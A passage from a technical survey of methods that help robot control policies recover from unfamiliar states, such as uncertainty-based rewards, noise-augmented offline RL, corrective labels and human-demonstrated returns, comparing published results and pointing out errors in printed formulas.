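After retraining with SeRO, all four walkers got up and returned to about their original performance. Hopper, for example, bent its upper body and used it to push itself off the floor.

Two simpler rewards did worse than SeRO's. With the ordinary task reward in every state, none of the robots recovered, and Ant learned to move along without turning over. With a reward of zero in OOD states, the robots learned more slowly and didn't regain their original performance. HalfCheetah never learned to right itself this way, because it would have had to reach a familiar posture by chance before it could learn from the reward that such a posture was better. SeRO's reward varies between postures on the floor from the start.

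In these runs, the researchers used a rule for when a robot had fallen to choose which reward it received. Kim and colleagues repeated the experiment with a threshold on d instead, and performance was similar. For these four robots, the uncertainty estimate could therefore both detect when a robot needed to recover and guide its recovery.

SeRO's reward only ranks the states that the robot reaches. The robot needs further trial and error to find actions that lead to better states, so SeRO doesn't provide a movement that works the first time the robot falls. At ten steps a second, 100,000 steps of practice would take nearly three hours, and a physical walker would spend much of that time thrashing and hitting the floor. Kim and colleagues worked only in simulation, so they did not have to deal with damage or with resetting the robot to the same posture for each attempt.

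### Agreement far from the data

Networks sampled with dropout can give similar predictions even where they have no training data. *Uncertainty-Based Out-of-Distribution Detection in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019) compared dropout with bootstrapped ensembles and found that only the ensembles reliably separated familiar states from unfamiliar ones. Even a version of dropout that adjusts its own dropout rate did not give reliably higher uncertainty for unfamiliar states.

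A follow-up, *Uncertainty-Based Out-of-Distribution Classification in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020), reached the same result and found that more dropout passes helped only somewhat. This may be because switching off units in one network produces versions that are too similar. Kahn and colleagues also warn that dropout underestimates uncertainty, so they combined it with bootstrapping.

Kim and colleagues chose dropout because earlier work on offline reinforcement learning had found its estimates accurate. Their four walkers recovered, so the estimates must have been good enough for those robots, but a builder can't assume they will be for another. If SeRO uses its own threshold and the estimate d is wrongly low for a robot on its back, the program gives the robot the ordinary task reward. Ant learned to travel upside down with that reward. The low d also strengthens the penalty for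 departing from the original policy, which never learned to get up.

The usual remedy is to train several networks separately. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Model Uncertainty Estimates* (2018) found that bootstrapping and dropout together detected new situations reliably. But *Disentangling Epistemic and Aleatoric Uncertainty in Reinforcement Learning* (2022) found that dropout and ensembles were both poor at detecting unfamiliar states that consisted entirely of noise. Deep kernel learning and posterior networks detected those states well.

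An ensemble can fail because its members extrapolate in the same way. Suppose two networks differ by 0.1 at the edge of the data and both outputs rise with a slope of 2 beyond it. Far from the data, they still differ by only 0.1, even if both are badly wrong. *Uncertainty-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning with Diversified Q-Ensemble* (2021) analyses this problem for Q-functions. When the Q-functions' slopes align along some direction, their variance for unfamiliar actions in that direction stays small, so an ensemble may need many members. The paper adds a training term that makes the slopes differ.

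### Variance and distance

Even if an ensemble disagrees strongly outside the training data, that disagreement may not help guide the robot back. A recovery reward should increase steadily as the robot approaches familiar states, but the ensemble's variance does not necessarily fall steadily along the way.

Moving to reduce the variance between models can take a robot away from the training data. Suppose two models learned from data near x = 0, and their predictions elsewhere differ by x(3 − x). Their variance is the square of half this difference. It is zero at the data, peaks at x = 1.5 and falls to zero again at x = 3, where the two curves cross. A robot at x = 2 that moves in the direction of decreasing variance ends up at 3, farther from the data. With more models, the curves are unlikely to all cross at the same point, but the variance can still dip in places with no data.

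Suh, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Fighting Uncertainty with Gradients*, found signs of such dips when they planned movements with ensembles. In one task, the planner had to swing up a pole hinged to a moving cart. When it penalised ensemble variance, a gradient method settled on worse plans than random search did, although gradients usually help with this many variables. They attribute this to local minima, which random search can escape. In another task, where each action was a 32-by-32-pixel image, the gradient method with an ensemble planned unrealistic images that worked badly on the true system.

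They replace the variance with a smoothed distance to the recorded points, whose gradient is a negative multiple of the log-density gradient. They prove that gradient descent on this distance, from a random start and with suitable step sizes, almost surely ends at a recorded point as the smoothing shrinks to zero. Their planner scored higher than MOPO, which penalises ensemble uncertainty, on seven of nine datasets in a standard benchmark of simulated running robots. The two methods differ in more than their penalties, so this is weaker evidence than the planning experiments. The planner needed one to two seconds per iteration, which is too slow for most recoveries.

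SeRO is less likely to get stuck in small dips in uncertainty because reinforcement learning maximises the sum of future rewards. The robot can pass through a posture with higher uncertainty if a better one follows. But it first has to find the better posture by exploring. Until then, any posture on the floor with unusually low uncertainty is the best one it has found.

### Familiar states that are no use

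Low uncertainty also doesn't mean that a state is a good place to continue the task from. For example, a dynamics model trained on many dropped hammers can confidently predict that a dropped hammer will stay on the floor.

Shithil and Liu (2026) show this effect on a real robot in *SEVI*. A Franka arm learning to plug in a USB connector sometimes got stuck between two neighbouring ports. They trained a network to predict the risk of failure using 20, 100 or 200 recordings of this kind of failure, then measured its uncertainty on 50 new ones. The uncertainty fell as the training data grew, as epistemic uncertainty should. But the arm was just as stuck, so an objective that only minimised uncertainty would have rewarded freeing it less and less.

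Henaff and colleagues similarly note that staying close to recorded driving trajectories keeps the model's predictions reliable, but produces good driving only if the recorded drivers drove well. SeRO partly avoids this problem because its original policy came from training runs that ended as soon as the robot fell, so the robot had gathered little experience on the floor. A policy trained on a mixture of good and failed runs would not have this protection.

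*Active Reachability Learning for Humanoid Recoverability Monitoring* (2026) explicitly distinguishes uncertainty from danger. Its exploration policy sends a humanoid towards states with high uncertainty to widen the training data, but avoids states with a high predicted chance of failure and low uncertainty. A policy that minimised uncertainty alone would treat these dangerous states as familiar and steer towards them.

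### Uncertainty from camera images

Reichlin and colleagues object that uncertainty objectives are hard to design and may require a probabilistic model that predicts future camera images. In the driving experiment, traffic is partly random because a car ahead may brake or keep going, and the estimate of epistemic uncertainty has to exclude that randomness.

Henaff and colleagues separate the two by writing a prediction as f(s, a, z), where z is a random input that stands for everything the model can't know in advance. If θ denotes the network's weights after dropout, the total variance is

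Var(ŝ) = Var_θ(E_z[ŝ]) + E_θ(Var_z[ŝ]).

The term Var_θ(E_z[ŝ]) measures how much the average prediction changes with the weights, which is epistemic uncertainty. The other term measures the spread that remains once the weights are fixed, which comes from the randomness of traffic. U penalises only an estimate of the epistemic term.

The model tended to use z to account for changes caused by the car's own actions, so its predictions responded too little to those actions. Henaff and colleagues reduced this problem by sometimes replacing the informative z with pure noise during training. They also had about two million recorded steps, more than 300 times as many as in Reichlin and colleagues' pick-and-drop demonstrations.

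The objection is weaker than it sounds. A version of the driving model without z made blurred predictions, but the policy trained on it still succeeded in 69% of runs, compared with 75% for the best version. Some uncertainty objectives also don't require predicting images. Kahn and colleagues' network predicts only a collision score from the image, and SeRO measures disagreement inside the policy without predicting anything. But SeRO's walkers received joint positions and velocities as numbers, so their recovery doesn't show that the same estimate would work with a camera.

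### Letting a vision-language model write the reward

A competing method from 2025 keeps SeRO's retraining but replaces the uncertainty reward with a recovery reward that GPT-4o, a model that accepts images and text, writes as code. GPT-4o first describes a picture of the robot in the unfamiliar state. From this description and a description of the task, it works out what the robot has to do before continuing. It then writes one function that rewards progress towards recovery and another that checks whether the robot can resume its task. The penalty for changing the old policy applies only when this check succeeds.

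The method restored performance with less practice than SeRO on three of the same four walkers, and about as fast as SeRO on the fourth, HalfCheetah.

The difference was much larger in two harder simulated tasks. In one, a humanoid trained to run started on the floor. SeRO did not learn to get it up, but with the method that uses written rewards, the humanoid learned to push its upper body off the floor with its hands, bend one knee and stand up. In the other, PushChair, a two-armed robot has to push a chair to a target without tipping it over, and retraining began with the chair already on its side. SeRO failed here too, while the robot retrained with the written reward succeeded in 79.8% of runs from this start, close to the original policy's 82% with an upright chair.

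The SeRO paper attributes the method's failures to poor uncertainty estimates in more complex states. This is plausible, but task performance alone doesn't establish it. Even with good estimates, the uncertainty in PushChair may have changed too little to guide the robot until it happened to lift the chair.

Reward code written by GPT-4o depends on the prompt and on access to the simulator's state. When the researchers removed the step in which GPT-4o works out the necessary behaviour, the code also rewarded moving the chair to its target, so the robot could have earned reward by pushing the chair along on its side. Without an example of reward code from another task, GPT-4o rewarded setting the chair upright but not reaching the chair first. The code also reads quantities such as the chair's tilt directly from the simulator. A real robot would have to estimate these quantities, and it would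 still need the practice that SeRO needs.

### Ensembles that retrain themselves

*Self-Repairing Recurrent Ensembles for Real-Time Recovery from Distribution Shift* (Lemmel, Wendel Garcia and colleagues, 2026) also uses an ensemble, but its method retrains the policy to work in the changed conditions instead of moving the robot back to familiar ones.

Each network in the ensemble receives a different random selection of the sensor readings. If one sensor fails, the networks that don't use it still produce sensible actions. Each network outputs a mean action μₙ and a variance σₙ², and the program combines them one after another. It updates the combined action μ̄, whose variance so far is σ̄², by

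μ̄ ← μ̄ + k(μₙ − μ̄), with k = σ̄² / (σ̄² + σₙ²).

Suppose one network outputs an action of 1.0 with a variance of 0.01, and another, because of a faulty sensor, outputs −1.0 with a variance of 0.09. Then k, the weight on the second action, is 0.1 and the combined action is 0.8, whereas a plain average would be 0. After every step, the program trains all the networks towards the combined action, so it doesn't need an expert to supply the correct one, and it gives more weight to the networks whose variance was high.

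Lemmel and colleagues tested this by shifting one joint-angle reading of a simulated ant, which stopped it from walking. Masked ensembles, whose networks each received only 50% or 70% of the readings, regained close to their original performance within 100 episodes of retraining. They didn't recover without retraining, and neither did a retrained ensemble whose networks received all the readings. When a sensor failed completely, recovery was only partial.

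The method depends on some networks being unaffected, which is reasonable for one faulty sensor but not for a robot on its back. In that position, most readings are unfamiliar at once, and the combined action may be no better than any single network's. The misled networks must also output high variance, but Kahn and colleagues point out that a network trained to output its own variance isn't guaranteed to do so for unfamiliar inputs. Lemmel and colleagues' results are therefore good evidence that the method can correct for sensor faults in simulation, but they don't resolve the objections to using uncertainty to guide a robot back to familiar states.

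### Uncertainty as a trigger

Uncertainty is easier to use as a threshold than as a reward, because a threshold only has to separate familiar states from unfamiliar ones, while a reward has to rank the unfamiliar states by how promising they are. *Post-Hoc Robustness for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) stops using a learned model's predictions when its ensemble disagrees too much. Without this rule, the method performed worse than the policy it was meant to improve. *Safe Domain Randomization via Uncertainty-Aware Out-of-Distribution Detection and Policy Adaptation* (2025) uses a variance threshold to decide whether a policy is fit for deployment.

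SEVI applies the same idea to recovery while a robot practises a task. Before each action, a safety network estimates the risk that it will lead to a failure such as excessive contact force. The network also outputs three numbers, ν, α and β, from which the program calculates the epistemic uncertainty

u = β / (ν(α − 1)).

Here ν works roughly like a count of the examples that support the estimate. With α = 3 and β = 1, raising ν from 1 to 20 lowers u from 0.5 to 0.025. If either the risk or the uncertainty exceeds its threshold, a recovery policy replaces the action.

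Shithil and Liu trained the recovery policy in advance on demonstrations in which a person steered the robot away from near-failures. High uncertainty can start a recovery, but it doesn't determine where the robot goes, because the policy's reward is only the negative of the predicted risk. This avoids rewarding the robot for staying in a familiar dead end like the gap between the ports.

For the USB task, each method had three training sessions of three hours on the real arm. The table gives the final success rate and the average number of unsafe events per session. All recovery methods used the same recovery policy.

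| Trigger for recovery | Success rate | Unsafe events |
|---|---|---|
| No recovery | 71% | 56 |
| Risk, standard safety network | 68% | 35 |
| Risk, SEVI's network | 66% | 32 |
| Risk or uncertainty, SEVI's network | 83% | 15 |

Recovery triggered by risk alone made training safer but did not improve the final policy. Adding uncertainty to the trigger halved the unsafe events again and raised the success rate by 17 percentage points. The combined trigger also led to 31% fewer unsafe events than uncertainty alone across this task and two simulated ones. Shithil and Liu did not test a recovery policy that was also rewarded for reducing uncertainty, so their results support the trigger more directly than the choice of reward.

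They also compared SEVI's uncertainty estimates with the usual alternatives after changing the cables and adding unfamiliar objects. On a ranking measure where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, SEVI scored 0.94, an ensemble 0.89 and dropout 0.62, which again suggests that dropout is the weakest choice. SEVI took 2.6 milliseconds per decision and the ensemble 8.2, but the robot acted ten times a second, so both were fast enough.

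Even so, SEVI's safety network detected only 57% of the unsafe runs in the altered scenes. Like the networks in the self-repairing ensemble, it has to estimate its own lack of evidence, and training can penalise false confidence only in situations that appear in the data.

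## Training a policy in advance to return

Most of the methods so far compute a way back while the robot is off course. Designers can instead train the policy in advance to output a corrective action whenever the robot enters an unfamiliar state. The robot then needs no density estimate or dynamics model while it runs, and usually no detector or handover, because the same policy handles both the task and the recovery.

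Training in advance suits robots that must decide quickly and returns that take skill, such as pulling a hanger back out of a shirt collar. But it requires data that pairs unfamiliar states with suitable actions. *RESETTLE* (2026), which presents a method for frozen policies, cites this extra data and the retraining as drawbacks. A run-time method is the better choice if the builder can't retrain the policy, or if the return is easy to compute but the disturbance is hard to foresee. For example, a gripper pushed 20 cm in any direction can follow a log-density gradient back, whereas a policy trained on 1 cm displacements may fail to return.

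### Adding noise to recorded states

Offline reinforcement learning leaves a policy untrained in states outside its dataset, as Mao and colleagues pointed out. *State Deviation Correction for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Shao and colleagues, 2022) shows that a run can easily begin in such a state. Each HalfCheetah run starts from a random point in a 17-dimensional space, but the standard dataset of a million steps contains only about 1,000 starting states.

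Their method, State Deviation Correction (SDC), creates unfamiliar states by adding noise to recorded ones:

ŝ = s + βε,

where ε is Gaussian noise and β is a small constant. A dynamics model M predicts where the policy's action leads from ŝ, and a transition model U predicts which states follow s in the dataset. The policy then has to

maximise E[Q(s, π(s))] subject to E[MMD(M(ŝ, π(ŝ)), U(s))] ≤ η.

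Q is the estimated future reward. The maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) measures how much two sets of samples differ, and Zhang and colleagues set its limit η to 0.05.

Suppose a recorded gripper at 30 cm moves 2 cm to the right and arrives at 32 cm. If the noise places a copy of the gripper at 33 cm, the constraint favours moving it 1 cm to the left, which also brings it to 32 cm. No recording contains that movement, so the policy learns it from the model's prediction. The policy no longer needs the model once training ends.

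Choosing β, the size of the noise, requires a guess about the disturbances the policy will face at deployment. Zhang and colleagues found that performance fell if β was too small, because the policy was never trained in unfamiliar states, or too large, because the target was too far away to guide the policy. The Gaussian kernel in the MMD probably contributes to the second problem, since its slope vanishes at long distances, just as a plain density gradient does.

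Jiang, Yao and Tan (2023), in *Recovering from Out-of-sample States via Inverse Dynamics in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, avoid predicting the next state. Their method, Out-of-sample State Recovery (OSR), trains an inverse dynamics model I(a | s, s′), which takes two successive states and estimates the action that leads from one to the other. The policy has to

maximise E[Q(s̃, π(s̃))] − λ E[KL(I(· | s̃, s′) ‖ π(· | s̃))],

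where s̃ is a recorded state with or without Gaussian noise, s′ is the recorded next state and λ balances the two terms. The second term pulls the policy towards actions that should lead to s′.

A weakness of OSR is that it trains the inverse model on shifted starting states but keeps the recorded actions as labels. In the gripper example, the model learns that moving from 33 cm to 32 cm takes a step of 2 cm to the right, when it really takes 1 cm to the left. Other recordings that approach 32 cm from the right bring the model's prediction closer to the correct action. OSR should therefore learn proper corrections where the dataset reaches the same state from several directions. A million steps of running may include enough of these approaches, but a few dozen demonstrations along one path may not.

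To test recovery, Jiang, Yao and Tan interrupted trained policies with 5, 10 or 20 steps of random commands. The stated size of these commands was 0.001, which is tiny on the robots' range of −1 to 1, so the robots may have gone limp rather than being pushed. The table gives scores before and after the longest interruption, on a scale where a random policy scores 0 and an expert scores 100. Conservative Q-learning (CQL) is a standard offline method that lowers the estimated reward of unfamiliar actions but does not address unfamiliar states.

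| Robot | CQL | SDC | OSR |
|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 62 → 42 | 101 → 83 | 95 → 92 |
| Hopper | 111 → 54 | 113 → 89 | 113 → 106 |
| Walker2d | 99 → 52 | 105 → 96 | 114 → 110 |

Both correction methods clearly helped after the interruption, but their advantage in normal runs is less certain. When Mao and colleagues reran the methods on 12 datasets for the same three robots, SDC averaged 59.6, CQL 59.1 and OSR 50.6. On one Hopper dataset, OSR scored 42, compared with 97 in its own paper.

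### Returning to good states or dense ones

SDC and OSR treat all recorded states as equally good places to return to. Mao and colleagues object that a dataset may contain many poor ones. Their method, SCAS, gives more weight to transitions that lead to states with a high value V, meaning a high expected future reward. Its policy has to

maximise (1 − λ) E[Q(s, π(s))] − λ E[exp(α(V(s′) − V(s))) ‖M(ŝ, π(ŝ)) − s′‖²].

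With α = 5, a transition that raises the value by 0.2 counts 2.7 times as much as one that leaves it unchanged. With α = 0, every familiar state counts equally again, and SCAS performed worse. SCAS had an average score of 67.5 on the 12 datasets and trained in 140 minutes, compared with 300 for OSR and 420 for SDC. When Mao and colleagues added noise to the robots' actions during testing, SCAS scored higher than SDC and CQL at every noise level.

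Jiang, Jiang and Tan (2026), in *Variational OOD State Correction for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, drop the specific target state altogether. Their method, DASP, rewards the policy for reaching any state with a high training density ρ:

maximise E[Q(s, π(s))] + λ E[log ρ(ŝ′)],

where ŝ′ is the predicted state after the policy acts in the noisy state ŝ. The displaced gripper at 33 cm could then continue to 34 cm if the data is dense there, instead of going back to 32 cm. One network both predicts ŝ′ and estimates its density. The program caps the density term at a threshold, so the policy gains nothing by crowding into the very densest states.

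DASP averaged 89.0 on 15 datasets, compared with 86.2 for a version of OSR with ten Q-functions. DASP had the higher final score in seven of nine interruption tests, but OSR lost a smaller share of its normal score in seven of the nine. DASP's higher scores after an interruption may therefore come mostly from a better policy to begin with, rather than better recovery.

Anyone implementing these methods should check the signs in the published objectives. As printed, the OSR and SCAS objectives would reward distance from the target or penalise the task reward. The DASP objective has the same problem unless its clipping function also reverses the sign. The formulas above use the signs that fit the stated purpose.

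None of the four methods has results from a physical robot. Their simulated robots also receive joint positions and speeds as numbers, so adding a little noise gives the readings of a slightly different posture. Adding noise to a camera image only makes the same scene grainy, so a robot with only a camera would need another way to generate unfamiliar states.

### A separate recovery policy from demonstrations

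Many robot datasets have no rewards. *Abstraction-Guided Policy Recovery from Expert Demonstrations* (Ponnambalam, Oliehoek and Spaan, 2020) presents RECO, a method that learns a separate recovery policy from demonstrations alone. RECO uses the fact that movements from one situation often work in another if the designer ignores the details that differ.

The main example is a simulated taxi on a grid that has to collect a passenger and drive to a destination. The taxi may end up on a square that no demonstration visits for this passenger and destination. A demonstration with a different passenger may still have crossed that square, and its movements show which way the road runs. RECO keeps only the taxi's row and column from the state, uses the movements recorded there, and plans a route to a square that the demonstrations do cover for the current passenger.

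The planner uses an invented reward that gives the taxi 1 in a state that the demonstrations cover, 0 for a movement that some demonstration made from the same square, and −1 for any other movement. Solving this planning problem in advance gives the recovery policy. During a run, the taxi follows the cloned policy in states that the demonstrations cover. In other states, it follows the recovery policy if its square appears in demonstrations of other trips, and otherwise requests help from a person.

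On a 10-by-10 grid with 3,600 possible states, RECO asked for help in less than 10% of episodes, even with few demonstrations. A cloned policy that asked for help whenever it was in an unknown state did so in over 60% of episodes. In a second simulation with continuous movement, RECO had no clear advantage over cloning. RECO relied heavily on the supervisor when there were few demonstrations, and the cloned policy managed well enough by itself when there were more. Ponnambalam and colleagues did not test RECO on a physical robot.

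The designer must choose which details to ignore, and this limits which states the taxi can recover from. For example, if RECO keeps only the row, it can return only to known states in the same column. For a robot arm, the natural choice would be to keep the gripper's position and ignore the object's. Demonstrations with the cup on the left could then show how to cross a part of the table that the arm never visits when the cup is on the right.

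Li and colleagues also train a separate correction policy, but its training data comes from other robot policies. They look for states from which π0.5 recovers less than 40% of the time and another policy recovers more than 60% of the time, and train a second copy of π0.5 on the other policy's successful recoveries. During a run, this copy takes over for 30 steps and then returns control.

### Computing corrections from a model or a path

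Behaviour cloning can learn the return without a second policy if the training data includes examples of it. Ke, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *CCIL*, compute such examples from the demonstrations. They define a corrective label as a state s_G and an action a_G that together lead to an expert state s*, up to a small error ε:

‖s_G + f(s_G, a_G) − s*‖ ≤ ε.

Here f is the change in state that an action causes. Ke and colleagues estimate f by training a dynamics model on the demonstrations, and they penalise the model if small changes in its input cause large changes in its output. This smoothness keeps the model's predictions usable a short distance outside the demonstrations.

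CCIL generates labels in two ways. BackTrack keeps the expert's action and searches for a state from which that action would lead to the expert's current state. DisturbedAction changes the expert's action slightly and searches for a state from which the altered action would lead to the expert's next state.

Suppose the expert moves a gripper 2 cm to the right, and DisturbedAction adds 0.5 cm upwards. The new starting state must then be 0.5 cm below the recorded one, so the policy learns to rise back to the path while moving right. BackTrack adds nothing to a straight, steady movement like this, because the state it finds is already in the demonstration. But where the path turns upwards, it finds a state the expert never visited, 2 cm below the corner.

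Ke and colleagues prove that the model's error at the new state is at most

ε_m + (K₁ + K₂) ‖s_G − s*‖,

where ε_m is its error at the recorded state, and K₁ and K₂ limit how fast the true and learned dynamics change from place to place. Contact makes these constants large, since moving a finger by a millimetre can decide whether it touches the object. A builder should therefore trust corrections less near contact.

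In *Data Efficient Behavior Cloning for Fine Manipulation via Continuity-based Corrective Labels*, Deshpande, Ke and colleagues (2024) account for this by measuring how steep the learned model is at each recorded state. They multiply the steepness by the distance to the generated state and discard the labels with the largest products. They tested CCIL on a physical arm holding chopsticks.

| Task | Behaviour cloning | With CCIL's labels |
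|---|---|---|
| Lifting a 1 cm cube | 23% | 83% |
| Inserting a Lego gear | 58% | 72% |
| Picking up a coin | 17% | 48% |

These gains are large for a method that takes no extra human time. The labels helped most when demonstrations were scarce. But the robot's positions came from a motion-capture system, which gives the dynamics model much cleaner data than a camera would. The corrections also start only one action away from the demonstrations, so they address gradual drift better than a hard push.

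Ma, Auddy and Toussaint (2026), in *Velocity Field Based Data Augmentation for Corrective Imitation Learning*, cover larger displacements by using a simulator. Their team at TU Berlin first lets a motion planner produce demonstrations, then starts the arm in random poses around each path and moves it with the velocity

ẋ = −α∇d(x) + ḟ(t).

Here d(x) is the distance from the arm's position x to the path, so the first term pulls the arm towards the path at a speed set by α. The second term is the velocity along the path, which keeps the arm moving through the task while it returns. Because the simulator carries out each movement, it can also record the camera images that a vision-based policy needs.

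They tested the idea on lifting a cube, with 200 planned demonstrations and 500 corrective runs. For comparison, they trained the same policies on 700 demonstrations with random starting poses for the gripper. During each test they moved the cube to a new place at a chosen step.

| Policy | Cube moved at step | Demonstrations only | With corrective runs | Random starts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple network | 30 | 15% | 60% | 60% |
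| Simple network | 70 | 0% | 35% | 30% |
| Diffusion policy | 30 | 80% | 95% | 95% |
| Diffusion policy | 70 | 30% | 60% | 90% |

The corrective runs helped, but so did ordinary demonstrations from varied starts, which did far better for the diffusion policy with a late disturbance. One reason may be that the velocity field returns the gripper to an old path, while the test moves the cube away from that path. A fresh plan from a new starting pose leads to the cube itself. The results cover only one easy task in simulation, so the field might still do better in longer tasks. A builder who already has a planner and a simulator should try random starts first.

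### Demonstrating the return by hand

Generated corrections depend on the designer's choice of disturbances. *RaC* (Hu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) instead collects corrections from unfamiliar states that the policy reaches through its own mistakes. An operator watches the robot attempt the task and takes over when failure looks imminent. The operator first moves the robot back to a familiar state, then completes the current step of the task. The run ends there, and the recorded return and correction are added to the training data. After each round of runs, Hu and colleagues retrain the policy by ordinary imitation learning.

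Hu and colleagues argue that moving backwards first is easier to learn, even though it undoes progress. A hanger has to enter a collar in one precise way, but it can come out to many different positions from which the robot can try again. If each attempt succeeds half the time and failures are independent, three attempts raise the chance of success to 87.5%.

Operators rarely demonstrate such returns unprompted. In a sample from DROID, a large public robot dataset, only 3.7% of episodes contained one. Even when operators intervened to rescue a failing policy, they mostly continued the task, and by later rounds they recorded about ten times as much correction as recovery. With RaC's rule, the ratio of correction to recovery stayed between one and two. To show operators where to return, the software overlays the camera view with a heat map of the gripper's positions in the original demonstrations.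 Operators follow this map of the training density instead of a gradient.

Hu and colleagues tested RaC on a physical two-armed robot, in three tasks of five to seven steps each. After training on five hours of data, the robot hung a shirt on a rack in 78.3% of 60 trials. The earlier system ALOHA Unleashed reached 75% on a similar task with 5,345 demonstrations, which Hu and colleagues estimate at 89 hours, assuming one minute each. The two systems were tested in different laboratories on different robots. In Hu and colleagues' own laboratory, RaC was at least twice as data-efficient as collecting more full demonstrations of the shirt task, and it also did better than interventions without the return.

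The five hours understate the human time. RaC's budget includes the runs in which the operator stepped in, but not those the robot completed unaided, although someone had to watch those too. At a 75% success rate, the budget leaves out three of every four runs. It also leaves out the time spent laying out the shirt and hanger again. Hu and colleagues don't report the total, so a builder can't work out from the paper how many hours RaC saves.

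Policies from later rounds also made more recovery attempts and succeeded more often. Those policies had trained on more data of every kind, so the correlation doesn't show that retrying caused the improvement. The comparison with interventions that lacked the return is better evidence.

Several newer methods try to get similar data with less work. *CARE* (2026) collects corrective demonstrations around failures the policy has had. *RoboCoEvo* (2026) recreates observed failures in a simulator, shifts the robot and objects to make variants, and uses a recovery program to produce the corrections. In *Recursive Self-Improvement of Visuomotor Policies through Local Recovery Supervision* (2026), a fixed teacher supplies corrections during data collection, and the student trained on them runs without the teacher. *EgoRecovery* (2026) uses first-person video of people performing recoveries themselves,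 which gave more than ten times as much usable recovery data per operator hour as steering a robot.

### What the designer has to supply

The methods differ most in what they require before deployment.

| Method | Reward labels | Extra human time | Source of unfamiliar states | Physical robot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SDC, OSR, SCAS, DASP | Yes | None | Noise of a chosen size | No |
| RECO | No | Choosing what to ignore | Demonstrations of other situations | No |
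| CCIL | No | None | States one action from the data | Yes |
| Velocity field | No | None, given a simulator and planner | Random poses around a path | No |
| RaC | No | Hours of supervised runs | The policy's own mistakes | Yes |

For a builder who has only demonstrations and accurate position measurements, CCIL is the easiest method to try. The offline methods make sense if the dataset already has rewards and covers a wide range of states, though they have not been tested on hardware. If a simulator and a working run-time recovery system are available, the recovery system can generate the training examples, as Gao and colleagues' system did for Push-T.

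RaC is worth the operator's time in long tasks where the policy's own mistakes cause most failures. It protects less against events that rarely happen while the operator is watching, such as a person bumping the arm. The operator could bump the arm on purpose, but would have to guess how hard and from which side, much as SDC's designer has to choose the size of the noise.

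## Setting the switch between recovery and the base policy

A run-time recovery system needs a rule for how much the recovery policy and the base policy each contribute. The robot may already have knocked something over if recovery starts too late, but starting too early interrupts runs that would have succeeded. The simplest rules blend the two policies' actions or switch between them at a threshold.

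### Blending the two actions

In the blend that Reichlin and colleagues use, the robot executes

w π(s) + (1 − w) π_R(s), with w = 1 / (1 + exp(−(ρ + b)/c)).

Here π is the base policy, π_R the recovery policy and ρ the training density. The offset b sets the density at which both policies have equal weight, and the temperature c sets how gradually the weight shifts between them. The printed settings are b = 2.0 and c = 0.5.

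If ρ is the density itself, recovery would hardly act with these settings. A density is never negative, so (ρ + b)/c is at least 2.0/0.5 = 4, and w is at least 0.98. The base policy would therefore keep 98% of the weight even in a state with zero density. That doesn't fit the experiments, in which recovery raised the completion rate after a push from 10% to 70%, or the paper's conclusion, which describes bypassing the base policy's action in OOD states.

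Either using the logarithm of the density as the input or reversing the sign of the offset gives sensible behaviour. The table shows the base policy's weight in each case.

| Density | As printed, raw density | Log-density input | Raw density, offset −2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 98% | 0% | 2% |
| 0.135 | 99% | 50% | 2% |
| 1 | over 99% | 98% | 12% |
| 2 | over 99% | over 99% | 50% |
| 4 | over 99% | over 99% | 98% |

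The log-density version seems more likely, because training a mixture density network already requires computing log ρ. If the program also followed the gradient of log ρ, that would explain why the displaced gripper always returned even though the plain density gradient almost vanishes far from the data. But this is only an interpretation, as the paper mentions neither change. Anyone implementing the blend should check the weight in a state far from the demonstrations before running the robot.

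Like the step constant η, these settings depend on the units. Suppose the density is a single Gaussian with a standard deviation of 5 cm in each direction, and the input is the log-density. With positions in metres, the base policy's weight falls from 90% to 10% between 18.9 and 21.6 cm from the centre, so the blend is almost a hard switch. With positions in centimetres, every density is a million times smaller, and the base policy's weight is close to zero even at the centre. A builder therefore has to choose the offset again for each robot.

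Blending the two policies' actions avoids a sudden jump in the command when control changes, which makes the movement smoother. But the average of two sensible actions may not be sensible. If one policy steers left around a post and the other steers right, the robot may hit the post.

The two actions can also cancel. If the base policy moves the gripper 1 cm outward and the recovery policy moves it 1 cm inward, the gripper stops at w = 0.5. A nudge outward gives the recovery policy more weight and a nudge inward gives the base policy more, so the gripper drifts back to the same spot and stays there.

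### Switching at one threshold

Gao and colleagues give one policy full control at a time:

π(s) if ρ ≥ ρ_min, and π_R(s) otherwise.

Here ρ is the average density at the object's keypoints. The actions can't cancel, and the designer has only one number to set.

The drawback is rapid switching at the boundary. In the example above, the base policy would keep taking the gripper out and recovery would keep bringing it back in. Noise in the pose estimate can also cause this, even when the object isn't moving. Gao and colleagues' program limits the rate of switching because it executes a whole sequence of actions before checking the density again. But if someone moves the bottle early in a sequence, recovery can't start until the sequence ends.

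Shithil and Liu test the base policy's proposed action rather than the state alone. The base policy keeps proposing actions during recovery and regains control once its proposals satisfy both the risk and uncertainty thresholds. This check is useful at handover because the next action may be unsafe even from a familiar position.

### Guidance above a distance threshold

Latent Policy Barrier (LPB) has no handover, because the base policy generates every action. Its threshold τ only switches the dynamics model's correction on and off, by multiplying it by

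g = 1 if δ(z) > τ, and 0 otherwise,

where δ(z) is the latent OOD score of the current image. A false alarm therefore adjusts an action instead of replacing it.

Performance still depends on the threshold, which Sun and Song varied in Transport and Tool-Hang. Setting it too high led to few corrections and a lower success rate, while setting it too low meant guidance could trap the robot in a local optimum. The trapping effect was strongest in Tool-Hang, where the robot could stall while inserting the hook into the base. One likely reason is that the nearest expert code often belongs to a state just before the insertion, so guidance tends to keep the robot there rather than push the hook in.

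Sun and Song chose the threshold τ by running the final version of each base policy and observing what worked, and they chose the guidance strength η by a grid search. They set τ to 1.1 in Libero-10, 1.4 in Tool-Hang, 2.8 in Transport, 3.2 in Push-T and 5 in Square.

These numbers can't show whether Square tolerates larger deviations than Tool-Hang, because each task has its own encoder and nothing in the training fixes the scale of its codes. Doubling every number in the codes and halving the next layer's weights would leave the policy's actions unchanged but make every squared distance four times as large. Tasks also differ in how much error they tolerate and how widely their demonstrations spread. A threshold set for one task and encoder is therefore meaningless for another task or after the encoder is retrained.

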